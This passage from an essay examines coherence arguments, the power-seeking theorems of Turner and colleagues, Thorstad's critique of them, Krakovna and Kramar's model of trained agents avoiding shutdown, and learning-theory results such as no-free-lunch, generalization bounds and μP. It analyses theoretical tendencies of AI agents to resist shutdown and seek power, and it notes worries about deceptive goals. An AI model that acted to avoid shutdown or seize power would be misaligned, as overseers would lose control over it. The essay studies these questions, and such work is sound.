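Grace expects such corrections to leave an agent close to where it began, but with less conflict among its preferences. An agent that values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting one exact sequence of trades. It would also waste less, and so pursue its aims more forcefully. Grace presents these as plausible guesses, and notes that pressure towards coherence has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts'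 *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) similarly concludes only that there is some pressure towards coherence, and arguably towards goals, in a system that is already a little goal-directed.

To use this conclusion, an engineer has to know whether the planned system will have anything like preferences, and whether the system or its makers can detect conflicts among them. The engineer also has to know how strong the pressure is, which nobody has measured.

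Other defenders say that the coherence theorems are about wasted resources. A bacterium searching for food has limited energy. Once a biologist counts energy as the resource and food as the aim, the theorems yield testable predictions about how the bacterium should swim. Similarly, if developers score an AI system by its final results, training will penalize it for going round in circles, even though some utility function over histories would favour doing so.

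This reply explains why the trivial utility function seems like a trick. It also assumes that the agent has a use for the resource and no special attachment to one way of using it. Both assumptions are usually easy to justify for a particular bacterium or training run, but the most general form of the argument leaves them out.

### Thornley on the missing theorem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley separately objects that the "coherence theorems" often cited by writers on AI risk do not exist. These theorems would show that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that a bettor whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem does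 concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley thinks advanced agents might not satisfy the completeness axiom. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its lost wedding album. If the agent were indifferent, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has a *preferential gap* between the egg and the album, and its preferences are incomplete.

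Such an agent could trade the egg and the dollar for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar. Its preferences allow both trades without requiring either. It can avoid the loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Since it has turned down the egg with the dollar, it would keep the album. Thornley argues that this rule blocks every money pump that exploits incomplete preferences. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades on offer, the rule also never makes it act against a preference.

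Johan Gustafsson, a philosopher who has written a book on money pumps, replies that the agent has no reason to keep to the rule at the later swap, because the egg with the dollar is no longer available and so shouldn't affect the choice. Thornley answers that Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, while the argument about AI depends on a prediction of what advanced systems will do. An agent that follows the rule keeps its dollar, whether or not its reasons are rational. This blocks the inference from "capable agents avoid dominated strategies" to "capable agents maximize expected utility". It doesn't show that training will produce agents with gaps, though Thornley has since used such preferences in work on AI systems that accept shutdown.

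Shah's claim that every agent can be described as a utility maximizer is compatible with Thornley's claim that some can't, because Shah's is about behaviour and Thornley's is about preferences. An agent with gaps in its preferences still does something in every situation, so Shah's construction gives it a utility function that matches its behaviour. But that function misdescribes what the agent prefers, because it assigns a number to every history and so leaves no gaps.

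### Premises that restore content

The claim about utility maximization can rule out some behaviour if the utility function may depend only on certain things. The agent that trades tea for juice, juice for coffee, and coffee for tea ends with the same tea and three pennies less. If its utility depends only on what it holds at the end, and more money is always better, then no permitted utility function makes this series of trades its best policy.

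Both conditions are necessary. If utility depends only on final holdings but money need not matter, the agent might be indifferent between all holdings. Every policy, including twitching, would then be optimal.

Restricting utility functions to final outcomes also excludes some sensible aims. A musician who wants to play a whole song would not be satisfied with playing the last note and falsely remembering the rest. People who keep promises care about how a result comes about as well as the result itself. The theorems don't require an AI system's utility function to ignore history, so the restriction is an extra assumption about the system.

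Another option is to allow only simple utility functions. A function that picks out one long random series of twitches needs a description about as long as the series, while a function that counts paperclips has a short description. This limit works only if it also excludes the simplest function, which gives every history the same value. Even then, "one point for each action that starts with A" is simple, but the agent that maximizes it is not goal-directed, so the utility function must also depend on outcomes.

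Shah expects an agent that contains an explicit utility function and maximizes it to be goal-directed most of the time, because an explicit function has to be fairly simple. An engineer who worries about goal-directed systems therefore has a reason to avoid that design. But the claim covers only agents with this structure, and coherence alone gives no reason to expect an agent to have it.

### Power-seeking under optimal policies

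Bostrom argued informally that agents with long-term goals have a reason to preserve themselves. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues stated a related idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) explains their model and then criticizes it.

The model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions that lead from each state to others, and a reward for each state. A discount rate *γ* between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The power of a state *s* measures how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

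Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the total discounted reward that the best policy collects starting from *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because power concerns the future. The fraction at the front keeps the result finite as *γ* approaches 1.

In one example from Turner and colleagues, an agent can enter a left room, a right room, or a shutdown state that it can never leave. Each room contains several states that the agent can move between. The researchers proved that, for most reward functions, one state has at least as much power as another if its future options include a relabelled copy of the other's options. Under some further conditions, moving towards the larger set of options also tends to be optimal. Shutdown offers the fewest options, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions.

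"Most" is defined here in terms of orbits. The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all functions obtained by rearranging its values among the states. A tendency holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many functions lead to it as to its opposite.

### From optimal to retargetable

Real systems seldom find the best possible policy, so Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). A decision procedure is *retargetable* if changing its parameters, such as its goal, can redirect its choices to other outcomes.

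A small case shows how the argument works. An agent can bring about one of three outcomes: it shuts down, or it keeps running and finishes task A, or it keeps running and finishes task B. Its goal assigns the values 3, 2 and 1 to these outcomes in some order, and it picks the outcome with the highest value. The orbit has six members:

| Value of shutdown | Value of task A | Value of task B | Agent's choice |
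|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Keep running |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Keep running |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Keep running |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Keep running |

Of the six ways to rank shutdown, task A and task B, four favour staying on and two favour shutdown. Swapping shutdown with either task in an ordering that favours shutdown gives one that favours staying on, and the four possible swaps give four different orderings. With 99 tasks instead of two, only 1% of the orderings would favour shutdown.

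Turner and Tadepalli state the general condition in terms of two sets of outcomes, *A* and *B*. A procedure is *n*-retargetable from *A* to *B* if, for every parameter setting that favours *A*, there are *n* rearrangements that make it favour *B*. The rearranged settings must all be different, and the procedure must allow them. It follows that in every orbit at least *n* times as many settings favour *B* as favour *A*. In the example, *A* contains only shutdown, *B* contains the two tasks, and *n* is 2.

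The proof doesn't require the agent to pick the best outcome. An agent that always picked the worst outcome would also keep running in four of the six cases. A *satisficer* accepts any outcome that is good enough. If it chooses at random among the outcomes worth at least 2, it always keeps running in the two orderings where shutdown is worth 1 and keeps running half the time in the other four, so its average chance of staying on is again two in three. The theorem does not apply to a procedure that always shuts down, whatever its goal, because that procedure is not retargetable.

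Turner and Tadepalli also discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which a player collects treasure from a series of rooms. Far more final screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so a procedure that can aim for any final screen will leave the room under most goals. But DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any of the reward functions they consider, so it isn't retargetable in this sense. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores much better and is probably far more retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, because a method is useful partly because developers can direct it to many different tasks.

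The theorem's conclusion also depends on whether the parameters redirect the agent towards different actions or different outcomes. Suppose the player has five possible first moves, and every move except climbing down a ladder is fatal. Most ways of rearranging rewards among the moves favour one of the four fatal ones, but most ways of rearranging rewards among the final screens favour the ladder, because a living player can reach more of those screens.

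### What a designer learns

Turning the table's count into a two-in-three chance that an agent resists shutdown requires a further premise about how agents come to have their goals. A designer who could set the values directly would give shutdown a 3 whenever shutdown was desirable, and the other rows would be irrelevant.

The theorem does help designers compare some designs, however. It counts against relying only on making an agent satisfice instead of maximize, since satisficers are retargetable too. It gives no such reason for concern about a system that imitates safe human behaviour and whose goal nobody can redirect by changing a number. In Turner's view, the results give a hint about which processes for producing agents are dangerous by default. They give only a hint because the theorem identifies retargetability as a feature to look for but does not establish whether a retargetable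 system will do any harm.

Turner and Tadepalli also list situations in which their results are not concerning or don't apply. An AI system may be aligned with human interests, as when people want a mapping robot to protect itself. Its decision procedure may not be retargetable, or may be retargetable only over immediate actions, which they consider less worrying but also less useful. Designers therefore face a difficult choice, because the flexibility that produces the tendency to seek power also makes an agent useful for many tasks.

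Turner later drew attention to the premise about rearranged goals. Developers usually reward a few observable features, such as points in a game. They would not write most rearrangements of a reward function over individual states, which would look like noise. Suppose developers train an agent to play a strategy game and reward it for a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If all the weights are negative, a well-trained agent throws its resources away. Rearranging the weights leaves them all negative, so no member of the orbit favours gathering resources. If any weight is positive, the agent has a reason to gather that resource and stay in the game.

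The tendency can even vanish if utility depends on actions as well as observations. Suppose an agent first either survives or dies, and then presses one of two buttons. A dead agent sees the same screen whichever button it presses. If utility depends only on what the agent sees, there is one history with death and two with survival, so the orderings favour survival four to two, as before. If utility also depends on which button the agent presses, there are two histories of each kind, and exactly half the orderings favour death. The twitching robot's trivial utility function depends on actions too. Limiting utility to observations therefore gives the power-seeking theorem its content, much as limiting it to outcomes did for the claim about maximization.

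Turner has also withdrawn the assumption that a reward function specifies an agent's goal. During training, reward helps determine how the network's parameters change. Turner and Tadepalli note that this need not produce an agent that tries to obtain reward in new situations. A theorem about how choices vary with reward can still apply to the whole training process if changing the reward changes what the trained agent does, but we can't use it to determine what a particular agent has learned to want.

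### Thorstad's criticisms

Thorstad argues that the theorems give little support to the fear that AI will permanently disempower humanity. Power would help with many goals, but it doesn't follow that agents will pursue it, let alone to a catastrophic degree. Money would help most people with most of their aims, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. In the theorems, "power" means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent could gain a great deal of power in this sense without taking any from humans.

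Another of Thorstad's criticisms, which he calls *designer neutrality*, concerns a drawback of the theorems' generality. They assume almost nothing about the people who build the agent. Thorstad's point can be illustrated with a person who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. If we rearranged the moral values of these four acts at random, most rearrangements would favour harming her, but that gives no reason to expect a person with ordinary morals to do so. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds that without assumptions about designers only a few tendencies remain: preserving options, preserving current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance.

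Defenders can answer that developers do not choose an AI system's values directly. They choose data and rewards, and the goals that result from training may not be the ones they intended. If developers make mistakes, and most possible mistakes would produce a system that favours staying on, the count of rearrangements becomes relevant. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that mistakes in training resemble random rearrangements. Thorstad accepts that choosing the right reward may be hard, but objects that people must argue for this rather than assume it.

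He also presents a dilemma by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. Dreamland contains more options than either of the rooms, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. If a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are all much alike and treat them much as it treats shutdown, then counting states was always a poor guide to its behaviour. If it would go to Dreamland instead, designers have an easy way to make it harmless.

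Turner's work on features suggests how a defender could accept the first possibility. If an agent's goals depend on a few features of the world, a thousand states with the same features count as one option, and Dreamland loses its appeal. But the defender then has to specify those features, which can't be derived from a theorem about agents in general.

Thorstad's remaining doubts are about how simple the modelled agents are. They are supposed to be clever enough to overpower humanity, yet the model has them collect rewards from states with no grasp of the reasons against doing so. He notes that existing AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgments. A defender could reply that understanding a moral reason is different from acting on it. Thorstad accepts this, but he wants an argument that advanced systems will lack the motivation to act on moral reasons. The power-seeking theorems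 don't provide one, because they leave open which goals an agent will have.

### Krakovna and Kramar's premise about training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, which appeared before Thorstad's paper, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to connect the theorems to training. They assume that an agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward function, from a *training-compatible goal set*. This set contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

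One example is CoinRun, a video game in which a player earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the training perfectly. When experimenters moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Now suppose the agent reaches a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. Krakovna and Kramar assume that from there it can't reach any state it saw in training. The rewards that a goal assigns to unfamiliar states had no effect on behaviour in training, so we can rearrange those rewards and still have a training-compatible goal. This lets them use Turner and Tadepalli's theorem without rearranging the rewards that training did settle.

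The proof swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can visit repeatedly. Suppose the discount rate is 0.9 and the agent can move to such a state and stay there. Its discounted visits add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. If shutdown is worth 5 and each visit to the other state is worth 0.4, staying there earns 4, so the agent prefers to shut down. After the swap, shutdown is worth 0.4 and staying there earns 50, so the agent prefers to stay. The swap works for any repeatable state whose discounted visits add up to more than 1, provided that no reward is negative.

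If there are *n* such states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals in each orbit favour avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, the share is at least 90%. To turn this share into a prediction, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to select any goal in the compatible set. They conclude that the trained agent will probably avoid shutdown in the new situation.

The result is narrower than the earlier theorems but more useful to developers, who can check whether training covers situations in which the agent may shut down. If it does, the rewards in those situations are no longer free to vary, and the current proof no longer applies. That doesn't guarantee that the agent will accept shutdown in other situations, but it is a reason to include such situations in training. Thorstad's first objection still applies, since avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity.

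Krakovna and Kramar call their assumptions simplifying and ask for research on how likely they are to hold. The most doubtful is that training selects a goal at random from those that fit the training data. Gradient descent, like every learning method, has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to arrive at some generalizations rather than others that fit the same data. If that bias favours goals under which the agent accepts shutdown, counting goals could give the wrong prediction, even if nine in ten would lead the agent to resist.

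## What holds for every learner and what needs a named architecture

Training data doesn't determine what a learner should do with new inputs, so the learner relies on its inductive bias. Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how well different learners handle such inputs. Some of its results hold for every possible learner, while others hold for one kind of network trained in one way. Engineers have tried both kinds of result on real systems, so learning theory provides a clearer test of the critics' argument than theorems about agents do.

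### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert proved the first no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s. The best-known one concerns supervised learning, in which a learner trains on correctly labeled inputs and must then label new ones. Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that all learners do equally well on inputs outside their training data when performance is averaged over all possible tasks, with each task weighted equally.

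A small case makes the proof visible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine somebody who wants to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds of bowl. The learner has tasted six kinds and knows their labels. Call the other two A and B, and suppose that the learner predicts that A is not tasty and B is. Four labelings of A and B fit everything it has seen:

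| True label of A | True label of B | Wrong predictions | Error on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tasty | Not tasty | B | 50% |
| Not tasty | Tasty | None | 0% |
| Tasty | Not tasty | A and B | 100% |
| Tasty | Tasty | A | 50% |

The average error is 50%. A learner that made other predictions about A and B would get the same four numbers in a different order, so its average would also be 50%. The labels of the six tasted kinds played no part in this calculation. It therefore comes out the same for each of the 64 ways of labeling them, and so for all 256 labelings of the eight kinds. In symbols, if *f* is the true labeling and every *f* is equally likely, then for every learner *A*

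average over *f* of (error of *A* outside its training data) = 1/2.

Data scientists often choose between learning methods by cross-validation. They hold back part of the data, train each method on the rest, and keep the one that does best on the part held back. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that does worst. Averaged over all tasks, the two procedures perform equally well. Wolpert infers that nobody has a formal reason to prefer cross-validation without some assumption about which tasks are likely.

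This result depends heavily on the equal weighting, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If all four labelings of A and B are equally likely whatever the other six kinds taste like, as they would be if a coin toss had decided the label of each kind of bowl, then tasting those six gives no information about A and B.

Real tasks are rarely weighted equally. Suppose all six tasted kinds were bad, and each of the two remaining kinds has a 90% chance of being bad too. A learner that predicts "not tasty" for both then has an expected error of 10%, while one that predicts "tasty" for both has an expected error of 90%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that all tasks have equal weight.

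Wolpert uses an even spread of tasks as a tool for comparing learners, though he doesn't believe real tasks are spread evenly. He warns that knowing the spread is uneven isn't enough to choose a learner. In his analysis, a learner's expected performance depends on how well it matches the probabilities of the tasks it will face. An engineer therefore needs to know which tasks are more likely and whether the learner's bias suits them.

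Sterkenburg and Grünwald take the valid lesson to be that every learner that takes in only data must have an inductive bias. They add that many standard methods also take in a *model*, a set of candidate rules that the user chooses. Some of these methods provably do nearly as well as the best rule in whatever set they receive. Such a guarantee is conditional but very wide in scope. It gives a reason to prefer cross-validation to its opposite, but it leaves the choice of candidate rules to the user.

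The theorem thus supports a pure form of the critics' third step, that what holds equally of all learners, averaged over all tasks, can't be a reason to choose one over another. It does offer some guidance to anyone who hoped to build a learner that needs no assumptions, since it rules that out.

### Bounds that count the rules

A *generalization bound* is a limit on how much worse a learner will do on new examples than on its training data. The simplest kind depends only on how many rules the learner chooses from. Suppose there are |*H*| rules and the training set contains *m* examples, drawn independently from the same source as the new ones. Then, with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

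new error − training error ≤ √[(ln |*H*| + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*m*].

A single rule chosen before seeing the data will seldom do much better on 10,000 examples than it does in general. But if the learner searches through many rules, one of them may do well by luck, and the term ln |*H*| accounts for this. With 2¹⁰⁰ rules, 10,000 examples and *δ* = 5%, the gap between a rule's accuracy on the examples and its true accuracy is at most about 6 percentage points.

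The formula holds for decision trees, neural networks and any other learner that selects a rule from a finite list. It is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem because it limits only the gap between the error on training data and the error on new data. If the labels were coin tosses, a learner with a short list of rules would do about as badly on its training data as on new data.

For large networks, the formula gives a bound too loose to be useful, which theorists call *vacuous*. A network with 1.65 million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has about 2 to the power of 53 million possible settings. With 50,000 training images, the formula limits the gap to roughly 1,900 percentage points, but the gap can never exceed 100.

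They had hoped to do better with subtler measures of a set of rules. One of these, Rademacher complexity, measures how well the best rule in the set can fit random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and then trained them again with the same settings after replacing every label with a random one. The results below come from runs without the usual techniques for discouraging memorization. Inception is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, while the plain network connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next.

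| Network | Parameters | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Inception | 1,649,402 | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Plain, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | True | 100% | 52.39% |
| Plain, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | Random | 100% | 10.48% |

The networks memorized every random training label, but their accuracy on new images fell to the level of guessing because random labels contain no pattern to learn. A larger version of Inception also reached 95.2% training accuracy on about a million randomly labeled images in 1,000 categories.

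A bound on the gap between training and test accuracy that depends only on the architecture and the number of images must cover both Inception runs, one with random labels and one with true labels. The gap was about 90 points with random labels, so the bound can't be lower than that, even though the gap with true labels was 14 points. Techniques that discourage memorization don't explain the difference either, since adding two of them raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

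In the rows with true labels, both networks fitted the training set perfectly and had similar numbers of parameters, but Inception's test accuracy was 33 points higher. An engineer could not have predicted this difference from the training data or the parameter counts, and would need a premise about the architecture.

### Why narrowing the set of rules didn't help

After these experiments, many theorists tried to count only the networks that gradient descent produces. Their bounds used quantities such as how far the parameters move during training. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested such bounds on a five-layer network trained to recognize handwritten digits. They varied the number of training examples, *m*, and stopped each run once the network classified 99% of those examples correctly by a fixed margin.

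The test error fell in proportion to *m*^−0.43, but the bounds grew at least as fast as *m*^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the error would drop to less than a third while the bounds would rise more than sixfold. The network in this test updated its parameters after every example, and the bounds were better with larger batches.

Nagarajan and Kolter attributed the problem to *uniform convergence*, the technique behind nearly all these bounds. It requires the training error to be close to the true error for every rule in the set simultaneously. They constructed a simple classifier for which this requirement must fail. Each input has a few coordinates that indicate its class and a huge number that contain only noise. Training adds up the examples, so the learned weights contain both the class signal and the noise from that particular training set.

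A new example's noise is almost unrelated to the classifier's record of the training noise, so the classifier gets the example right. But if we reverse the noise in every training example and keep the class signals, the classifier gets all of the altered examples wrong. Positive and negative noise are equally common, so the altered set was as likely to be drawn as the original, and a uniform convergence bound has to allow for it. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that, with enough noise coordinates, the gap between training and true error can be below any small *ε* while the tightest possible uniform convergence bound is at least 1 − *ε*. This remains true even if the bound covers only the classifiers that the training method could produce.

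They found the same pattern in a trained two-layer network. Their proof doesn't cover training with explicit penalties such as weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at each step. It also doesn't rule out other proof techniques, and later researchers have obtained better bounds by measuring the trained network itself.

### Bounds that use the trained network

One way to do this is to compress the network. If a network has a 1,000-bit description, it is one of at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ networks with descriptions of that length, however many parameters it has. The number of bits can then replace the parameter count in the bound.

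Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, derived a generalization bound for language models from three measurable quantities: the number of parameters per word-piece of training text, how much the model's loss varies from one word-piece to the next, and how much accuracy the model loses when its parameters are rounded to a few bits. In a typical case, the training loss is about 2 nats per word-piece (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the bound adds at most 1.8. Random guessing would give a loss of about 11, so the bound is informative, though it is nearly double the training loss.

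Strictly, the guarantee applies to a rounded and slightly blurred copy of the model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) raises this problem for earlier work on language models, where a bound proved for a compressed version may not hold for the original.

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, found a way round it. They train a second, simpler network for which a good bound exists. Then they run both networks on unlabeled examples and count how often their answers differ. The original network can be wrong only where the simple one is wrong or where the two disagree, so

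error of the original ≤ error of the simple network + rate of disagreement.

The researchers can calculate an upper limit for each term on the right. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) instead replaces the parameter count with a count of the features that a language model uses. The table compares some of the results.

| Source | System | Measured | Guaranteed | Guessing |
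|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bazinet and colleagues | Handwritten digits, compressed helper network | 0.50% error | 3.45% | 90% |
| Bazinet and colleagues | CIFAR-10, compressed helper network | 5.84% error | 35.06% | 90% |
| *Sparse Semantic Dimension* | GPT-2 Small | 7.37 bits | 14.84 bits | 15.62 bits |
| *Sparse Semantic Dimension* | Gemma-2B | 6.43 bits | 13.60 bits | 17.97 bits |

On CIFAR-10, an older bound based on the size of the network's weights gave about 4 × 10²¹ percent, while the best figure that Bazinet and colleagues report is 17.36%. They obtained it by training a helper network on a random part of the data and using the rest as an ordinary test set. The bound for GPT-2 Small is only slightly better than guessing, and with a smaller calibration sample it rose to 20.11 bits, which is worse than guessing.

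The tightest results for a model of useful size come from Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They studied a four-billion-parameter language model trained on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The starting model was fixed in advance, so only the changes from later training count towards the description length. They trained a strong teacher model and distilled it into a student whose changes compress, on average, 14,796 times better. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. Its guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of its actual accuracy, and above the starting model's accuracy in all four domains.

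These bounds suggest that a claim can be broad without being empty. Like Carnot's limit, the inequality from Bazinet and colleagues holds for any design and becomes informative once someone measures a particular one.

But they offer an engineer less help than Carnot's limit does. A builder can estimate temperatures before building the engine, but most of these measurements require an already trained network. Finzi and colleagues think a short formula probably can't capture small differences between architectures. They say they aim to understand why large models generalize, and they leave changes to training methods to others.

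### Carrying settings from small networks to large ones

A different kind of result helps engineers choose a *learning rate*, the number that sets how far the parameters move at each step of gradient descent. A rate that is too low slows training, and one that is too high makes the network's outputs grow uncontrollably. Engineers usually find a good value by trial and error, which is too expensive when a single run costs millions of dollars. They would like to tune a small network and copy the setting to a large one, but the best value normally changes with the network's *width*, the number of units in each layer. In one test with a plain network, it shifted about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192.

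Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) largely solved this problem in *Tensor Programs V* with the *maximal update parametrization* (μP), a set of rules for scaling a network's starting weights and learning rates with its width so that a training step has about the same effect at any width.

Their simplest example has one input *x*, *n* hidden units and one output. *U* lists the *n* weights into the hidden units, and *V* lists the *n* weights out of them. The output is (*V*·*U*)*x*, where *V*·*U* is the sum of the products of matching entries. In the standard setup, the entries of *U* start with variance 1 and those of *V* with variance 1/*n*, so the output starts at a moderate size.

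A training step with a learning rate of 1 adds *θU* to *V* and *θV* to *U*, where *θ* depends on the error. The new output includes the term *θ*(*U*·*U*)*x*. Since *U*·*U* is a sum of *n* squares that average 1, this term is about *nθx*. That is 256*θx* in the narrow network and 8,192*θx* in the wide one, so a learning rate that works for the narrow network can be far too large for the wide one.

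Under μP, the entries of *V* start with variance 1/*n*² instead, and the learning rates are 1/*n* for *V* and *n* for *U*. The troublesome term becomes *θ*(*U*·*U*)*x*/*n*, or about *θx* at every width. The change to *U* contributes *θn*(*V*·*V*)*x*, which is also about *θx* because *V*·*V* is now about 1/*n*. Lowering a single learning rate for the whole network would not work as well, because some parts of a wide network would then hardly learn.

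The full rules treat input, hidden and output weights differently. They also differ between plain gradient descent and Adam, a popular optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter, and they change one formula inside the transformer. Each rule assumes something about the network's structure or how it learns, and these assumptions let engineers get exact numbers.

Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. Tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model. The resulting model beat the published GPT-3 of the same size on most of the tests they highlight and was comparable to the version with 13 billion parameters. Part of the gain may come from the new model's different form of attention and higher numerical precision.

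They also tried 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million parameters and used μP to carry one of them to BERT-large, which has 350 million. This again beat the published results, but copying the settings without μP made training fail. By the measure of design content used earlier, choosing one combination out of 256 gives 8 bits of guidance about a model they had not yet trained.

### Where the transfer fails

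The original paper reported that settings that control memorization don't transfer, because their best values depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. It also found that the best scale for the starting weights transferred poorly between networks of different *depth* (number of layers). *Don't be lazy* (2025) found that under μP the best learning rate also shifts with depth, and proposed a modified rule called CompleteP. Transfer across widths has a better record, and *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) extended the tests to models with up to 10 billion parameters.

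A more surprising problem is that μP's derivation relies on an assumption that, in tests, held only briefly at the start of training. The derivation assumes that a layer's updates line up with its inputs much more closely than its weights do, by a factor that grows with the square root of the width. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) measured both alignments while training language models and found that the ratio between them soon fell to about 1 at every width.

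For the rest of training, μP's rule made the updates in wide networks too small relative to their weights. Learning rates transferred well only with a variant of weight decay that cancels this effect, and poorly with the standard variant. The recipe had worked in practice even though its main premise was false for most of each run. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mainly makes the start of training gentler, and that engineers can get most of the benefit by raising the learning rate more gradually.

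Extra premises can even make a recipe worse. Some recent language models combine transformer layers with state-space layers, which read text in order and keep a running summary of fixed size. Theorists had shown that the theory behind μP does not cover state-space layers, and had derived special rules for them. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the original μP with these special rules on seven small architectures. With the original μP, the best learning rate for each architecture was the same at all three widths tested. With the special rules, it changed with width in all six architectures that contained state-space layers.

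The derivation of the special rules assumes that the width and the running summary both grow without limit, and experiments with plain gradient descent supported it. In practice, engineers keep the summary at a fixed size and use a variant of Adam, which seems to balance the different layers by itself. The special rules therefore described the architecture more closely but assumed training conditions that engineers don't use. Seo and colleagues tested learning rates spaced roughly a factor of three apart, so they could have missed small shifts, but the comparison still weakens the assumption that each added premise improves guidance, since a premise helps only if it is true of the system that engineers build.

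### Which goal training instils

A version of the oatmeal problem arises in alignment. In the CoinRun experiment, "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fitted the training perfectly, just as four labelings fitted the six tasted bowls. A claim about all learners isn't enough to predict which goal the agent will acquire, because one possible learner would learn to reach the coin and another to reach the end. The prediction also requires a premise about the inductive bias of the learner in use.

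Krakovna and Kramar supplied such a premise when they assumed that training is equally likely to select any goal consistent with it. Like Wolpert's equal weighting of tasks, this assumption substitutes for knowledge that nobody has. The image experiments give a reason to doubt that training selects so evenly. Inception could have represented countless rules that fitted the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly but failed on new photographs, yet training reliably produced rules that worked on them.

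Even a tight generalization bound can't fill the gap. Zhu and colleagues note that their guarantee fails when the mix of tasks differs from the one in training, unless there are labeled examples of the new mix. Alignment researchers worry most about this situation. A model could satisfy the bound by behaving well on everything that resembles its training data, yet pursue another goal elsewhere.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and funds safety research, makes inductive bias a central topic of its research agenda. AISI's *Learning Theory* points out that infinitely many functions can match the training data and still differ on other inputs. AISI therefore asks which choices of optimizer or architecture most strongly favour helpful over deceptive behaviour. *Learning Theory* also notes that separate training runs with identical architectures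 can end in different kinds of solution, so naming the architecture may not be enough. The distillation experiments of Cloud and colleagues also suggest this, since whether a student model picked up its teacher's traits depended largely on its starting parameters as well as its data.

These findings favour the proposal to base alignment research on the science of deep learning, but that science can't yet provide the predictions that alignment needs. According to AISI, most explanations of why language models fail in unfamiliar situations are after-the-fact stories, and few could have predicted the failure. Developers have no counterpart to μP for measuring which goals training favours in a small model and applying the result to a large one. In its agenda, AISI asks whether simple scaling laws could forecast the model size at which signs of deceptive goals appear, and says it knows of no earlier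 work on this question.

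## Impossibility theorems that rule out classes of designs

An *impossibility theorem*, which proves that no system in a class can meet a set of requirements together, can do more than remove designs from an engineer's list. Its proof relies on assumptions, and any system that does meet all the requirements must break at least one of them. This suggests a procedure:

1. State the requirements and the class of systems exactly.
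2. Prove that no system in the class meets all the requirements.
3. List the assumptions that the proof uses.
4. Build a system that breaks one of the assumptions, and test whether it meets the requirements.

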